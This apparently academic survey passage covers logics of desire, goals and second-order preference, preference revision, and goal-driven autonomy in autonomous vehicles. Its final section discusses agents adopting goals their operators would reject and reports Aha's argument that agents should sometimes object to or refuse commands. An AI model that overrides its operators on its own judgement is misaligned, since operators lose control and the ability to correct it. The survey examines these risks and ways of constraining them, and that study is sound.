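The new desire stays linked to the desire to brush. Anything that takes priority over brushing also takes priority over finding a drugstore, and if the traveller no longer wants to brush, he no longer wants to find one. Khan and Lespérance also tie a subgoal to its parent but do not require the subgoal to be useful. The traveller's new desire is useful because it comes from the step at which his plan failed.

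The logic does not explain why he thought of toothpaste. The metarule gives him a desire for every resource that his standing desires require, but most people go through the day without thinking about those resources. Wassel and Thomason attribute his noticing to memory and attention, which they think may not be suitable for logical treatment. They also take the standing desire for granted, as the result of childhood training.

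In his review of Horty's book, Thomason asks how an agent could learn its default rules. A default rule allows exceptions, so when a case does not fit, the agent has to decide whether the case is an exception or the rule is wrong. Thomason knew of no good theory of this. In some recent work on reinforcement learning, people make the judgement. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a set of Horty's default rules limits a reward-driven agent to morally permissible actions. A human "moral judge" objects when the agent violates an obligation, and an algorithm updates the rules in response. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also builds Horty's theories into such an agent. These rules specify what the agent ought to do while it pursues its reward, so they do not supply its goals. Thomason points out that goals differ from obligations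 because they also involve desires.

### Conflicts that appear only in planning

Two desires may look compatible until the agent tries to plan for both. Wassel and Thomason adapt an example from Martha Pollack, who worked with Bratman on planning agents. A major conference invites a computer scientist to speak, but she already intends to go to a family reunion, and she is about to move house and start a new job. The two desires conflict only because the reunion and the conference take place at the same time.

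Wassel and Thomason call an extension that includes a plan for achieving its desires a *plan extension*. They call two desires practically incompatible if no plan extension satisfies both. They represent the scientist's earlier commitment to the reunion by raising its priority. In their version, professional advancement still outranks the reunion, so she goes to the conference.

This gives an agent some of the stability that Khan's optimising agent lacks, because a slightly better option would not displace a goal the agent has already adopted. A much better option still could, whereas Khan's committed agent would keep its goal even then. But Wassel and Thomason do not specify how large the increase in priority should be or how the agent would update its priorities. They only outline this example and leave open whether the approach would work outside toy domains.

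### Wishful thinking

Default rules can describe what is probably true as well as what is desirable. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, combined both kinds in one theory, marking belief rules with B and desire rules with D. In one of his examples, a hiker expects rain, believes that rain will make him wet, and would rather stay dry:

- B: it will rain.
- B: if it rains, I will get wet.
- D: if it rains, I will not get wet.

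If all three rules had the same priority, there would be an extension in which the hiker stays dry. He would conclude this only because he wanted it to be true. Thomason prevents such wishful thinking by giving belief rules priority over desire rules.

That is not always enough. Suppose someone would like a decaffeinated coffee and believes that she can have one only if the café serves it:

- D: I have decaf.
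- B: if I have decaf, decaf is available.

She has no belief that conflicts with her desire, so both rules apply, and she concludes that decaf is available. To exclude this, Thomason adds a test. The agent combines a set of conclusions with a plan and checks whether all the conclusions follow from its beliefs and the plan's steps, without using the desire rules. Her conclusion about decaf fails the test because she has no evidence for it and her plan does not bring it about. The test also rejects the plan of a man who has left his umbrella at home and proposes to get it by waiting.

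The agent must also treat conflicts between beliefs differently from conflicts between desires. Thomason describes an agent that wants to clear block c. It has one reason to believe that block a is on top of c and another to believe that block b is. Each belief leads to its own extension and its own plan. The agent should not choose a plan because its outcome is better, since that plan may rest on the false belief. If a failed attempt would do no harm, the agent can try one plan and then the other.

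Wassel and Thomason avoid these problems by using default rules only for desires and stating each of the agent's beliefs as a firm fact. The traveller then cannot assume that a drugstore is probably open.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, separate belief from desire by reversing the direction of some rules. They argue that default rules suit reactions to what an agent has observed, whereas desires concern what it anticipates. The coffee drinker reasons backwards from her aim of having decaf to the requirement that decaf be available. She then intends to have decaf if it is available, without concluding that it is. They also use backward rules to explain priorities. For example, an agent that has promised to meet a friend helps a drowning child instead, because it ranks saving lives above keeping promises. This makes the values behind the decision explicit, but the designer still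 has to rank those values.

### The compromise dessert

A dieter may want a slice of cheesecake exactly as much as she wants to keep to her diet. A sensible compromise would be a low-calorie dessert, which would reduce the craving without doing much damage to the diet. Wassel and Thomason show that their method cannot produce this answer. Let C mean that she eats the cheesecake and K that she keeps to her diet. With the fact that she cannot do both, the theory is

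W = {¬(C ∧ K)}, D = {⊤ ⇝ C, ⊤ ⇝ K},

where ⊤ is a premise that always holds, and neither rule has priority. It has two extensions, one containing C and the other containing K. The low-calorie dessert is in neither, because she has no motive whose conclusion is that she eats it.

The designer could add a motive for eating the low-calorie dessert, but by assumption the dieter does not have one. Rewriting her craving as a desire for something sweet would also work, but it would change what she wants. Numerical scores handle this case easily. Suppose the cheesecake scores 10 for the craving and 0 for the diet, skipping dessert scores 0 and 10, and the low-calorie dessert scores 5 and 8. The low-calorie dessert then wins with a total of 13, against 10 for each of the others. In a default theory, however, each motive either succeeds or fails completely. Wassel and Thomason suggest that representing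 compromises may require fundamental changes to the logic, and leave the problem open.

### Ordered lists of acceptable outcomes

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, let a motive include second and third choices. In their example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday:

saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch a film.

The symbol ⊙ means "or, failing that". This one rule yields four attitudes. Suppose that Alice believes John is away, and that a regulation temporarily forbids visits to her parents' building.

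| Attitude | How the logic selects it | Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Every outcome on the list, unless a stronger rule opposes it | All three |
| Goal | The most preferred outcome that no competing preference rules out | Visit John |
| Intention | The most preferred outcome that does not conflict with her beliefs | Visit her parents |
| Social intention | The most preferred outcome that is also not forbidden | Watch a film |

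A "goal" here is what Alice would most like, even if she knows she cannot have it. Her beliefs affect what she intends but not what she wants, so the logic excludes wishful thinking from her intentions. Rao and Georgeff's agents start with separate sets of desires and intentions, which the designer must keep consistent, whereas Alice's intentions follow from her preferences, her beliefs and the rules that apply to her, and change when any of these do.

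The lists partly solve the dieter's problem. If she lists the low-calorie dessert as her second choice after cheesecake and ranks her diet above her craving, her goals will be to avoid cheesecake and eat the low-calorie dessert. But someone has to put the compromise on the list beforehand. And if she cannot rank the diet against the craving, neither list produces a goal on Governatori and colleagues' account.

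The main advantage of this logic is speed. Governatori and colleagues give an algorithm that finds all the conclusions of a theory, and prove that its running time grows in proportion to the theory's size, which is the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of basic statements. They report that most competing frameworks take exponential time.

They achieve this with a simple language that has no variables, so a rule about every parcel has to be written as a separate rule for each parcel. A rule may have a goal as a premise, which lets the system reason from the fact that it has the goal. But a rule's conclusion cannot nest one attitude inside another, so the system can never derive the goal of having or giving up another goal. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that translating ordinary descriptions into such rules is difficult.

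### Desire with other things held equal

In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) use preferences between complete states of the world to define what it means for a condition to be desirable, which neither default rules nor lists of outcomes explain. The simplest definition would be that an agent desires p if it considers every state where p holds at least as good as every state where it does not. They prove that this definition fails as soon as the agent has more than one desire.

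Suppose a household robot wants the house not to burn down and the newspaper to stay dry. The first desire implies that a saved house with a wet newspaper is at least as good as a burnt house with a dry one, and the second implies that the burnt house with the dry newspaper is at least as good as the other outcome, so the robot must be indifferent between them. In general, this definition distinguishes only between achieving all, some and none of one's desires.

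Doyle and colleagues therefore compare states that differ only in p. An agent desires p if it considers the state with p at least as good as the state without p, whatever else is true in both. The robot wants a dry newspaper and a house that hasn't burned down, and it prefers each whether or not it gets the other, but it can still care more about the house.

Desires in this sense can depend on circumstances. Someone who wants to wear a raincoat only in the rain has no general desire to wear one or not to wear one. Once he takes it as given that he will be standing in the rain, he desires to wear the raincoat.

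The definition also provides a test for rules that derive one goal from another. Planners often split the goal "p and q" into the goals p and q, but an agent can desire both together without desiring either separately. For example, a walker may prefer wearing both shoes to wearing none, and none to only one. The language GOAL derives a separate goal for each book from the goal of buying two books, so it would also give the walker a separate goal for each shoe. If the second shoe were lost, she could end up wearing only the first, which she likes less than wearing none.

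Wassel and Thomason's metarule for resources can fail the same test. Under this rule, a robot that wants to mow the lawn would derive a desire for petrol. But if storing petrol is dangerous, having some is desirable only if the robot actually mows the lawn. Doyle and colleagues conclude that designers who use such rules must add assumptions about the agent's preferences or defend the rules as useful shortcuts.

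Relative desires do not by themselves determine what an agent should do. The robot could have both desires and still care more about the newspaper than the house, so a designer who wants it to save the house must add that preference. In the companion paper *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle therefore call goals an insufficient basis for choosing actions. Likewise, the dieter could prefer the low-calorie dessert to both of her other options, but the logic would not derive this from her desires to eat cheesecake and to keep to her diet.

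## Ranking one's own preferences: second-order preference and its logic

A *second-order preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. For example, a dieter who craves cheesecake may wish that she did not crave it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of personhood on such wishes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), and logicians and economists have since studied them as second-order preferences. A system with second-order preferences could represent one of its goals as a goal it would rather not have, even while it still acts on it.

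### Wanting to be moved by a want

Course notes from Pomona College set out Frankfurt's definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves him to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. It is a *second-order volition* if the person also wants that first-order desire to be his will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to desire the drug so that he can understand their craving, but does not want that desire to make him take any.

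Frankfurt then compares two addicts, who both have a desire to take the drug and a desire not to (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire not to take it, so when he takes the drug he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, does not care which desire he acts on. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, so Frankfurt argues that having second-order volitions, not being rational, is what makes someone a person.

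By this test, Liu and Schubert's agent ME is a wanton, since it compares music with food on a scale of points and has no attitude toward the scale itself. Doyle's SEAN comes closer because it carries out second-order deliberation, but this ranks reasons rather than preferences.

### What each ordering ranks

A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but prefer to prefer abstaining. He would be contradicting himself if both preferences belonged to a single ranking of the two acts. Two proposals from the 1970s avoid the contradiction by having his second preference rank something other than those acts.

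Richard Jeffrey's proposal, in *Preference among Preferences* (1974), was to let preferences be about preferences. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes the device as a connective, Pref, that joins two sentences to make a third. Write S for "I smoke" and A for "I abstain". The smoker's two preferences are then

S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A).

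According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), the grammar of Sören Halldén's main system of 1957 allowed one preference inside another, but that of Georg Henrik von Wright's influential logic of 1963 did not.

Jeffrey could nest preferences because of what he thought they ranked. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974) he argues that people rank propositions, and that the agent is part of the world those propositions describe. "I prefer abstaining" is then a proposition like "it is raining", and the agent can rank it too. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probability. Suppose the smoker values the four possibilities as follows:

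| | He smokes | He abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **He prefers smoking** | 6 | 4 |
| **He prefers abstaining** | 2 | 9 |

Tonight the smoker will almost certainly have the craving whatever he does, so smoking is worth about 6 to him and abstaining about 4. But if he preferred abstaining, he would almost certainly abstain, and that would be worth about 9. The same consistent set of values therefore leads him to prefer smoking and to wish he preferred abstaining.

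The example works only because the smoker cares about what he prefers as well as what he does. If smoking were worth 6 and abstaining 4 regardless of his preferences, a preference for abstaining would lead him to the worse result, and he would rather keep his preference for smoking. An agent can reason the same way about a change to its own utility function.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that economists expected a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). A person with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". He suggested ranking whole orderings against each other. For example, a smoker might have one ordering that describes his choices and another that describes what he thinks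 he should do, and rank the second above the first.

| | What it ranks | The smoker's case |
|---|---|---|
| First-order preference | Acts or outcomes | Smoking above abstaining |
| Frankfurt's volition | Desires, as causes of action | He wants the desire to abstain to win |
| Jeffrey's preference | Propositions, including those about preferences | "I prefer abstaining" above "I prefer smoking" |
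| Sen's ranking | Complete orderings | The ordering with abstaining on top above the one with smoking on top |

Later authors have used the same term for other things. In *A logic of higher-order preferences*, Jiang and Naumov (2024) rank agents. Their operator L means "likes those who", so an agent with the property LL(is a philosopher) likes those who like philosophers. They give a complete set of axioms and show that a program can always decide whether a formula follows from them. But a smoker might like people who prefer abstaining without wanting to share that preference. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, Ji presents an economic model in which "preferring a preference" means preferring to behave as if one held it. That would fit a smoker who wants to turn down cigarettes in company, but not one who wants to be rid of the craving.

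### Revising an order without starting again

None of these proposals explains how the smoker's first-order preferences should change if his second-order preference prevails. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) supply a method adapted from belief revision theory.

Suppose a dispatcher believes that a parcel is in the van and that the van has reached the depot, and concludes that the parcel is at the depot. If she then learns that it is not, she has to give up at least one of the first two beliefs, but logic does not determine which. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give AGM its name, proposed general conditions for making such changes rationally. The agent should accept the new information, stay consistent and give up no more than it has to. Theorists in this tradition also use a plausibility ranking of possible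 states of affairs to model the agent's choice of what to give up.

Haret and Wallner start with a strict ranking of options and some new preference information that the agent must accept. They treat only the comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking, the *direct comparisons*, as things the agent was explicitly told. The others follow by transitivity, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

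Suppose the smoker ranks his options after dinner, from best to worst, as a cigarette, nicotine gum and abstaining from both. His direct comparisons are "cigarette over gum" and "gum over abstaining". His wish to be someone who prefers abstaining gives him a new comparison, "abstaining over cigarette", which would form a cycle with the other two. To accept it, he has to give up one of his direct comparisons, and Haret and Wallner determine which one by ranking the comparisons themselves. They credit the idea to Sen, although he ranked complete orderings of the options rather than single comparisons.

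Suppose he would rather keep "gum over nothing" than "cigarette over gum". The revision then goes as follows.

1. He accepts "nothing over cigarette".
2. He adds whatever follows from the old and new comparisons together and is not part of a cycle. Here there is nothing to add. If he had also ranked cigars below everything else, they would stay at the bottom.
3. He adds the contested comparison he ranks highest, "gum over nothing". By transitivity, gum is now also better than a cigarette.
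4. He tries the next one, "cigarette over gum". It would create a cycle, so he leaves it out.

His new order is gum, nothing, cigarette. A different ranking of the comparisons would have led elsewhere:

| Comparison he would rather keep | Comparison he gives up | Revised order |
|---|---|---|
| Gum over nothing | Cigarette over gum | Gum, nothing, cigarette |
| Cigarette over gum | Gum over nothing | Nothing, cigarette, gum |
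| Neither more than the other | Both | Nothing over cigarette, with gum unranked |

The last row follows from a rule that the agent adds either all tied comparisons or none of them. This leaves him with an incomplete order. The method has to start from a complete order, so he may be unable to use it again.

Someone trying to give up cigarettes would presumably want the result in the first row. But one of Haret and Wallner's two example rankings favours comparisons near the top of the old order, and it produces the second row, where resolving to abstain has made nicotine gum the smoker's last choice. Haret and Wallner intend their method to make such choices coherent and do not try to say which choice is right.

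In *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, Lorini (2021) revises desires without ranking comparisons. The agent receives a condition, such as "I do not smoke a cigarette". A *radical* revision ranks every state where the condition holds above every state where it does not. A *conservative* revision only moves the least desirable of the states that violate the condition to the bottom. With three options, both versions put the cigarette below gum and nothing. This avoids the odd result about gum but requires a stronger input, since the smoker's new preference was only between the cigarette and nothing.

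### The postulates and what they imply

Haret and Wallner also characterise their method by four postulates that do not mention a ranking of comparisons:

- **Sources.** The revised order has no cycles. It contains all the new information, some of the old direct comparisons (or none), and whatever follows from these by transitivity.
- **Preservation.** It keeps everything that the old and new comparisons jointly imply and that is not part of a cycle.
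- **Stability.** Revising by two pieces of information at once gives the same result as revising by one and then adding the other, provided that the addition creates no cycle. This takes two postulates, one for each direction.

The first postulate prevents the smoker from forming preferences that have no basis in his old order or the new information. He may not conclude that having nothing is better than gum while leaving gum and cigarettes unranked against each other, because "nothing over gum" was in neither and could follow only if he kept "cigarette over gum".

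Stability sometimes fails. An agent might have the old order a, b, c, d and rank "a over b" as the comparison most worth keeping, then "b over c", then "c over d". On learning "d over a", it keeps the first two and gives up "c over d". If it learns "c over a" at the same time, it can no longer keep both of the first two, so it gives up "b over c" and can then keep "c over d", although it values that comparison least. Haret and Wallner therefore apply the stability postulates only to *coordinated* information, meaning roughly that the second piece does not rule out a combination of old comparisons that the first allowed.

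With that restriction, a representation theorem holds. A method satisfies the postulates exactly when it gives the same results as working down some ranking of comparisons. An observer can recover the ranking by giving the agent information that rules out keeping both of two comparisons and noting which one it drops.

So a system that revises its preferences coherently behaves as if it ranked the preferences themselves, even if nobody wrote that ranking down. It may still be unable to reason about the ranking, which, like the thermostat's goal, may exist only in an observer's description. A designer who wants the system to cite the ranking as a reason has to store it in the system.

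### The regress

If the smoker can evaluate his desires, he can also evaluate that evaluation, and the Pomona notes raise the question of why one should stop at the second order. Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, which leaves no further question. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that this merely forbids going to higher orders, and called it arbitrary. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". He turned instead to *wholeheartedness*, an undivided commitment, which Greenspan says was initially a way to stop the regress.

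Not everyone can be wholehearted. In *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, Levine imagines someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe enough conflict of this kind would leave a person a "helpless bystander" to the forces that move him.

The regress is less of a problem for the formal theories. Jeffrey's grammar allows preferences of any order, but an agent need not have them all. In Haret and Wallner's framework, the number of levels is finite. An order of n options has n − 1 direct comparisons, and a strict ranking of those has n − 2 direct comparisons. The smoker has three options, two direct comparisons between them and one between those comparisons, which leaves nothing more to rank. No higher comparison can overrule that last one, but this does not justify it.

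### Why the higher order should win

Watson's more serious objection was that a second-order volition is just another desire. When it conflicts with other desires, the fact that it is about a desire does not explain why it should take priority.

Examples suggest that a second-order desire sometimes should not override a first-order one. Knobe's *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024) begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. But suppose a man has learned from his family that grief is weakness. He wants to mourn his father and wishes he did not want to. Here the first-order desire seems to have the better claim. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, quoted in the post *Stanovich on CEV*, compares revising one's own desires to repairing a boat at sea, where one has to stand on some planks while replacing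 others and may choose a rotten one to stand on.

Haret and Wallner do not explain why a higher-order preference should have authority over the preferences it ranks. They stipulate that the agent must accept the new information, and they deliberately leave its source open. Their method therefore cannot distinguish reform from relapse. If a former smoker prefers having nothing to chewing gum, and gum to cigarettes, and a craving then makes him prefer a cigarette to having nothing, the method revises his ranking to fit the craving as it would for any other new preference.

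One can reply that a theory of revision has a narrower purpose: to make the change orderly once someone has decided which preference takes priority. Belief revision also starts by accepting the new information, but that information is often evidence about the world, which gives the agent a reason to accept it. A new preference has no comparable backing. In an artificial system, the designer can decide directly which preferences have authority, for instance by ruling that the owner's corrections always count as new information and the system's own impulses never do. The system would then follow the ruling without any reason of its own to think it right.

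Jeffrey's framework suggests that second-order preferences may not need special authority. The smoker ranks all his propositions together, so his second-order preference matters when he can change his preferences. It gives him a reason to take a course that would remove the craving, because the life it leads to is worth 9, but no reason to refuse tonight's cigarette, which on the numbers above is still worth 6 against 4. This would disappoint anyone who thinks that the unwilling addict already has a reason to refuse the drug.

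That reason may come from whatever supports his second-order preference, such as the harm the drug does, and not from the preference's position in a hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preference logics with "two-layer" models, which store the reasons for a preference, such as priorities or values, alongside the preference. In such a model, the smoker could record that he wants to prefer abstaining because smoking damages his lungs, and the mourner could record that he wants not to grieve because his family disapproved. Each could then question the reason, as SEAN does, instead of asking only which of his preferences is higher-order.

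## Vehicles that choose new goals when the world surprises them: goal-driven autonomy

The smoker revises his preferences because he disapproves of them, but a robot at sea more often has to revise its goals because something has happened that its operators did not plan for. It may be unable to ask them what to do, since some underwater vehicles are out of contact for weeks. Researchers in *goal reasoning* build agents that can choose and change their own goals in such situations. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, points out that an agent needs this ability only if nobody can list in advance the right goal for every situation. An agent with a complete list could look the goal up.

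### From a surprise to a new goal

Much of this work starts from a model called *goal-driven autonomy*. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced it in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, along with an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which they tested in a simulator for training US Navy officers in anti-submarine warfare. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) describe its parts in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*. Their example involves a storm and an agent taking cargo to port on a vessel called ship1.

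1. **Predict.** The planner finds a sequence of actions that would bring ship1 to port. For each action it also lists what should be true afterwards, such as that ship1 is at the next waypoint.
2. **Notice a discrepancy.** The agent compares the expected facts with those it observes. It observes signs of a storm, which it did not expect.
3. **Explain it.** The agent looks for assumptions that would account for the discrepancy, and settles on an approaching storm.
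4. **Formulate a goal.** A rule says that signs of a storm call for the goal (sheltered ship1), and gives that goal a level of importance.
5. **Decide which goals to pursue.** The agent adds the new goal to its pending goals and passes the most important one to the planner, which starts the loop again.

Logic and ordinary code divide the work as follows:

| Step | Logical statements | Ordinary code |
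|---|---|---|
| Predict | The current facts, the goal, the effects of actions and the expected facts | The planner's search |
| Notice | The expected and observed facts | A comparison of the two sets |
| Explain | The discrepancy and the assumptions that account for it | The search for assumptions |
| Formulate | The rule's condition and the new goal | The matching of rules to the situation |
| Decide | The pending goals | The ranking by importance |

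For the third step, ARTUE uses a relative of Doyle's Truth Maintenance System, which records the assumptions behind each conclusion. The agent therefore has the information to explain that ship1 is heading for shelter because the agent saw signs of a storm, inferred that one was coming and applied a rule. But it has no record of why the rule is a good one, so it could not work out that a submarine might do better to dive. Wassel and Thomason's traveller, by contrast, wants to find a drugstore only as long as he wants to brush his teeth.

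Experts wrote ARTUE's rules by hand, so it can adopt goals that weren't part of the original mission, but only ones its designers anticipated. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot respond to a situation for which it has no rule. Not every surprise calls for a new goal. Kondrakunta and Gogineni, in *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, distinguish an *anomaly*, where the world differs from what the agent expected, from a *problem*, an anomaly the agent needs to deal with.

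### Changing a goal as little as possible

When a goal becomes unachievable, the agent may do better to keep part of it than to replace it. Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta (2017), in *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems*, treat both responses as *transformations*. A transformation δ has preconditions and a result, just as an action does in a planner. Given a state s and a goal g, the agent selects a sequence of transformations and applies them in turn:

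β(s, g) = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g))) = g′.

One transformation returns the goal unchanged, so keeping a goal is also a decision. Another adds a new goal without needing an existing one, as ARTUE does when it detects a storm.

Cox and colleagues work through an example with toy blocks. The goal stable-on(A, D) requires block A to be on block D with mortar between them, while on(A, D) requires only that A be on D. The agent has a hierarchy of predicates in which "on" is the parent of "stable-on". A transformation called *generalisation* turns a goal p(x, y) into p′(x, y) if three preconditions hold:

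- p is in the hierarchy, and x and y are objects in the current state.
- p has a parent, p′.
- The current state contains too few resources for p(x, y).

The agent has to build a tower of four blocks with mortar at all three joints, but only one piece of mortar is left. The agent has one level that plans and acts, and a *metacognitive* level that monitors the first.

1. The planner looks for a way to achieve stable-on(A, D), stable-on(C, A) and stable-on(B, C), and finds none.
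2. The metacognitive level checks whether the planner has produced a plan, and records the missing plan as an anomaly.
3. It adopts a goal of its own, that the first level should have an achievable goal.
4. It plans a single action for this purpose, which is to transform the first level's goal. The result is on(A, D), on(C, A) and stable-on(B, C).
5. The planner now succeeds, and the agent can build a tower with mortar at the top joint only.

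The goal in step 3 is about another goal, and the agent plans for it much as it plans for towers. Cox and colleagues make the goal change an explicit transformation, separate from the planner, so that it works with any planner and the agent can reason about it. They could instead have had the planner check for mortar and use a plainer method when there is none, which would save the time spent on a failed attempt.

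They tested the method in 260 runs with varying amounts of mortar and numbers of goals. Each block in a tower earned one point and each mortared joint earned another, so the tower above would earn five of a possible seven points. When there was enough mortar, agents with and without transformations scored the same. When mortar was scarce, the agent with fixed goals could score zero because it got no plan, while the agent that could transform its goals still earned points. The fixed-goal agent was a weak baseline, and a planner that drops the goals it lacks the mortar to achieve and pursues the rest would have been a harder test.

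The scoring also assumes that a plain tower is worth most of what a mortared one is worth. The hierarchy records that "stable-on" is a kind of "on", but not why the mortar was needed. If the tower has to withstand shaking, the agent should perhaps wait for more mortar instead. Khan and Lespérance's agent could keep the original goal on its list and return to it when mortar arrived. Cox and colleagues provide an inverse transformation, which turns "on" into "stable-on" when resources are plentiful. Its preconditions do not require that the goal once included mortar, so it could also upgrade a tower that was always meant to be plain.

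Cox and colleagues warn that an agent could retract every goal it has, since an empty plan achieves an empty set of goals. They leave open how an agent should decide whether to change its goal or its plan.

### How little has to change in a classical planner

ARTUE was built for a world that it can only partly observe and in which other agents act. *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* (Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, 2022) shows that goals can change without either condition. It starts from *classical planning*, in which the agent knows the whole state of the world, each action has one possible outcome, and only the agent's actions change the world. An adventure game comes close to this, except that its characters keep giving the player new quests.

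To handle the game, Cardona-Rivera and colleagues drop the usual assumptions that a solution is a fixed sequence of actions and that planning is over before the agent acts. They also drop an assumption that the standard list leaves unstated, that goals never change. They then add invariants and modifications to the description of a problem. *Invariants* are conditions that the agent must maintain, and when one fails, the agent checks whether its goals should change. *Modifications* are templates for changing goals. Like a classical action, each has lists of its preconditions, what it adds and what it deletes.

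The sample modification is a quest to fetch something. Its precondition is that the player and another character are in the same place, and it adds the goal that the other character has a certain item. The sample leaves out the character's request, so a program that followed it literally could adopt the goal of giving any item to anyone the player met. The omission is harmless in a sketch, but it shows how easily a rule can produce goals its designer did not want.

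Cardona-Rivera and colleagues define the problem but do not yet give an algorithm that solves it. They also report a more sceptical view from Paredes and Ruml (2017), that planning at several levels of abstraction makes goal reasoning unnecessary. On that view, an agent with the standing goal of keeping its ship safe would not need a new goal when a storm came, because finding shelter would be a subgoal of keeping the ship safe.

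### A survey in Chesapeake Bay

In work they describe as preliminary, Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) installed a goal-driven agent on a real underwater vehicle. The agent ran on a single-core processor aboard the 19-kilogram vehicle. According to Aha's account of the trials, the vehicle's goals were to reach a starting point, survey a region as it would when looking for mines, and return to its launch point. During the mission it would encounter a surface vessel that it had not planned for.

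| What the vehicle detects | How it explains this | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Engine noise | A vessel is within range | Continues the survey |
| Sonar pings | A hostile vessel is within range | Retreats to a safe point |
| No more pings | The hostile vessel is no longer there | Resumes the survey |

The agent stored its expectations and observations in its planner's logical language. It compared facts directly but allowed some tolerance for measured quantities such as depth. It then used rules to generate goals with priorities, and planned for the highest-priority one.

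It responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and in all six runs in the water, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. During the runs in the water, the vehicle travelled at the surface or 75 centimetres below it.

The surface vessel was simulated, even during the trial in the bay. The agent received its sounds already labelled as "engine noise" or "active pings", so it did not have to interpret sonar. The water was calm, the mission was short, and the designers had decided beforehand that retreat was the right response to pings. The trial therefore shows that the loop can run on a small vehicle's own computer and control it in real water, but provides no evidence that the agent could recognise a hostile vessel or judge whether to retreat. In a later paper, *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) note that their earlier models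 reacted by selecting a single goal, without estimating the cost of pursuing it.

Aha also describes a more demanding test, in simulated air combat. A goal-reasoning agent controlled four aircraft against four controlled by RIPR, a program that former fighter pilots had helped design. The agent won 165 of 200 engagements and lost 5. It also beat versions of itself in which the researchers had simplified one component, such as the part that manages goals. Each of the agent's goals was a list of target values between 0 and 1 for desires such as staying safe or disrupting the enemy's movements, rather than a logical sentence. The result supports changing goals during a mission, however the designer writes them.

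### Goals that the operators would reject

Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained", because an agent that is free to select its goals may select one that its operators would reject. The survey vehicle could do this even with its simple rules. Because it has no record of why the survey matters, it would retreat even if the pings came from a friendly ship, or if a convoy was waiting for the survey and the operators would rather risk losing the vehicle than delay the survey. In one hostile run it circled at the safe point until the other vessel left, so an enemy could presumably hold up the survey by staying and pinging.

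One remedy is to permit only certain goals. In a system that Aha's group designed for disaster relief, the agent selects its goals from a network that an expert has approved. Each vehicle then follows a controller that a program derives from a specification in temporal logic and that is guaranteed to satisfy it. The specification can require, for instance, that a vehicle short of fuel returns to base. The guarantee covers how a vehicle pursues a goal but not whether the agent selected the right one. Powell and colleagues describe an agent that goes back to delivering cargo after a storm while a nearby ship is asking for help. Delivering cargo and helping ships are both permitted goals, but the agent has picked the wrong one. A short list of permitted goals would also leave the agent without a suitable goal in some situations that goal reasoning is meant for.

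A second proposal is to give the agent motivations that limit which goals it selects. Addison, in *la VIDA*, imagines a household robot called Alfred, separated from its family and stranded on an island with no floors to vacuum. Alfred scores possible goals by their usefulness and by how well they fit its personality and values, which include benevolence and security. In Addison's experiments, an agent with these motivations achieved more useful goals on average than one without them. But she entered most of the data about each goal by hand, including its usefulness, and the experiments did not measure whether an owner would have approved. Alfred also weighs its values against usefulness, so it might choose a goal that conflicts with them if the goal is useful enough. Its motivations change with experience, so a designer's initial limits may not last.

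The operators could instead insist on approving every new goal. This would protect them from unwanted goals while they were in contact and understood the situation, but a vehicle that has to wait for approval cannot respond to a surprise when it is out of contact. Alternatively, the agent might ask only when it is unsure. Powell and colleagues built a version of ARTUE that learns which goals to select in this way, with a program that knew the right answers acting as the expert. When the expert also corrected every mistake after each trial, the agent reached 90 per cent of the original ARTUE's performance after 5 trials in one scenario and 15 in another. Without any corrections, it could fail catastrophically, because it asked only when unsure and so its questions could not correct a wrong assumption it had confidently made early on.

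Aha also argues that operators are sometimes wrong, and wants some agents to be able to object to a command or refuse it. An agent might know that the command will fail or would put someone in danger. To settle the disagreement, the agent and the operator would have to compare reasons. The survey vehicle could supply some, since it can trace its retreat to the pings and to its belief that a hostile vessel was near. The operators could also store their reasons for the survey, as Cohen and Levesque attach a reason to a goal, along with how much risk the survey justifies. But they would have to do so before the vehicle left, without knowing which reasons a surprise would make important.

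## Proving that an action is permitted given one's intentions: the double-effect system

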